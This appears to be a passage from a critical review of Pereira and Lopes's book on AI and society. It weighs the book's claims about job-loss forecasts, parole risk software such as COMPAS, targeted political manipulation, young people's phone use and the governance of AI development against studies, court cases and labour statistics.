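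The other reports come no closer to the forecast. PricewaterhouseCoopers, in *Will Robots Really Steal Our Jobs?* (2018), put almost 20% of jobs at high risk of automation by the late 2020s, which may be the source of the forecast's upper figure. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in the OECD's *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, put 14% at high risk and gave no date. The experts Pew surveyed for *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) split almost evenly on whether technology would destroy more jobs than it created by 2025. The forecast looks like a misreading that counts every job a machine might affect as a person out of work.

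It is too early to call the forecast for 2030 false, but there is little sign of it in the United States. Unemployment there was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). It would have to reach about 19% within a few years to fit the forecast.

The low unemployment rate hides some weakness in the labour market. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though analysts had expected them to add around 90,000. Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. But AI need not be the reason for the weakness. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), thinks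 that with almost no net immigration the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment from rising. Rainey even credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

The prediction that wages would fall has a little more support. According to Rainey, hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than before. But Pereira and Lopes expected falling wages to come with mass unemployment and richer owners. One year of pay lagging behind prices does not show that owners gained, and inflation could explain the lag without AI.

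### Parole and the record of other people

Pereira and Lopes also object to software sorting people by statistical type. Their example is an American prisoner who applies for parole (page 14). The judge is busy, so a program compares the prisoner's age, ethnicity, religion and home area with those of people released earlier, and reports in a fraction of a second whether people like him did well. Pereira and Lopes complain that "each case is not a case", because the program treats the group and society as unchanged. The verdict then goes into the record and confirms the pattern for the next prisoner.

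Some details are doubtful. In most American states a parole board decides on parole, though judges do use such programs for bail and sentencing. COMPAS, the best known of them, does not take race as an input. Pereira and Lopes also mention the defence that busy judges decide worse, especially after lunch, but the effect of lunch seems to be the reverse. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests just after a food break and almost none just before one. Critics later attributed part of the pattern to the order of the cases.

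The point about the record is sound but needs refining. If the record includes what released prisoners went on to do, the program learns from a mistaken release when the prisoner reoffends, but it can't learn from a mistaken refusal, because the record can't show what the prisoner would have done if released. Suppose only ten people of a certain type ever got parole and six of them reoffended. If the program's advice against releasing anyone else of that type is followed, it will get no more data, and its advice about everyone like them will continue to rest on those ten cases.

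Research on COMPAS partly supports Pereira and Lopes's suspicion. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend about 65% of the time. Groups of people with no legal training, who read a short description of each defendant, were right about 67% of the time. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) found that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. A program can produce such a gap without data on race, for example by counting earlier arrests.

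Still, an experienced judge also compares a prisoner with people she remembers, and her memory is harder to inspect than a program's record. Pereira and Lopes's complaint is strongest where the prisoner cannot find out why the program classified him as it did, and so cannot respond to its reasons. On page 78 they make the same complaint about software that rejects job applicants or advises on medical treatment without giving reasons.

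Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A program that used only age, ethnicity, religion and district, as Pereira and Lopes describe, would probably be illegal there. One that also weighed the prisoner's convictions might be legal because of the word "solely", but the Act would class it as high-risk and require human oversight. The Act does not apply to American courts. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, provided the scores did not determine the sentence.

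### Manipulation, young people and control

Sorting people by type is useful to campaigners as well as courts. Pereira and Lopes accept on page 66 that false news is as old as politics, but they think the danger is new because companies now know in detail what each audience believes and can give each one different content, until nobody has a standard for telling reliable news from the rest. They mention Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy notorious for using Facebook data in election campaigns, but offer no evidence that it changed anyone's vote. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate was that contact from campaigns and advertising had no effect on which candidate Americans chose. Such experiments would not detect a gradual loss of trust in all news, so Pereira and Lopes could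 still be right about that.

Pereira and Lopes add that manipulation encourages a "mosaic society", in which feminist, LGBT and anti-racist movements put group interests above common values. They don't support this claim, which is questionable because those movements usually appeal to a common value, equal treatment.

Chapter 6, on the omnipresence of algorithms, makes a useful distinction between a program that runs correctly and a model that is true, since a computer can apply a bad theory without error. Much of the rest of the chapter seems to be decades old. Pereira and Lopes warn that someone who buys a chess book may soon find a microcomputer seller at the door. They also claim that programmers cannot copyright their programs, though European law has given programs copyright protection since the early 1990s. Their complaint about bureaucracy is less dated. They say that offices design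 forms to suit the computer, and that people with unusual problems find nobody to explain the decision.

In chapter 15, Pereira and Lopes distinguish symbiosis, in which people cooperate online and remain individuals, from syncretism, in which they lose their individuality in the group. Wikipedia and shared software are examples of symbiosis. But Pereira and Lopes see too much syncretism among young people, whom they describe as impulsive, dependent on their phones and without enough time to organise the information they take in. They write that teenagers avoid telephone calls because a conversation is unpredictable.

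The evidence for this is thin. Pereira and Lopes rely on Sherry Turkle's book *Alone Together*, several psychoanalytic writers and a newspaper column, and admit that hardly anyone outside psychoanalysis had paid attention to the problem. They compare young people waiting for replies to their posts with mice that keep pressing a button to stimulate their own brains. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Well-being is not the same as attention or a sense of identity, but the comparison with mice suggests a much larger effect.

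According to Chapter 19, the machines are controlled mostly by private companies, which do much of the research and rush products to market before testing them properly. Pereira and Lopes doubt that any single institution could govern the whole field, and they probably wouldn't want one to. They suggest rewards and punishments like those in Pereira's simulations. Developers could share knowledge with cooperative rivals and shut out the others, while bodies such as the European Union could offer research money and courts could impose fines.

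They even list cyber-attacks on teams that refuse to collaborate as a possible punishment (p. 146), without discussing the law. In a simulation, a punisher loses a fixed amount of payoff and the game continues, but a real company that attacked a rival would be committing a crime. It might well claim to be acting for safety when it only wanted to win.

Pereira and Lopes prefer universities to watch over all this, because governments, the media and even charities may have their own interests. They concede that universities have been under pressure for decades to serve industry. Pereira's own research on the race to develop AI received money from the Future of Life Institute, which also sponsored the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI that the chapter presents with approval. The book discloses the funding, which is not improper, but it shows how hard it is to find disinterested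 monitors. They also want a national ethics commission for AI that answers to the president of parliament rather than the government. This would give the commission some independence, but a Portuguese commission would have little power over a company in California or Shenzhen.
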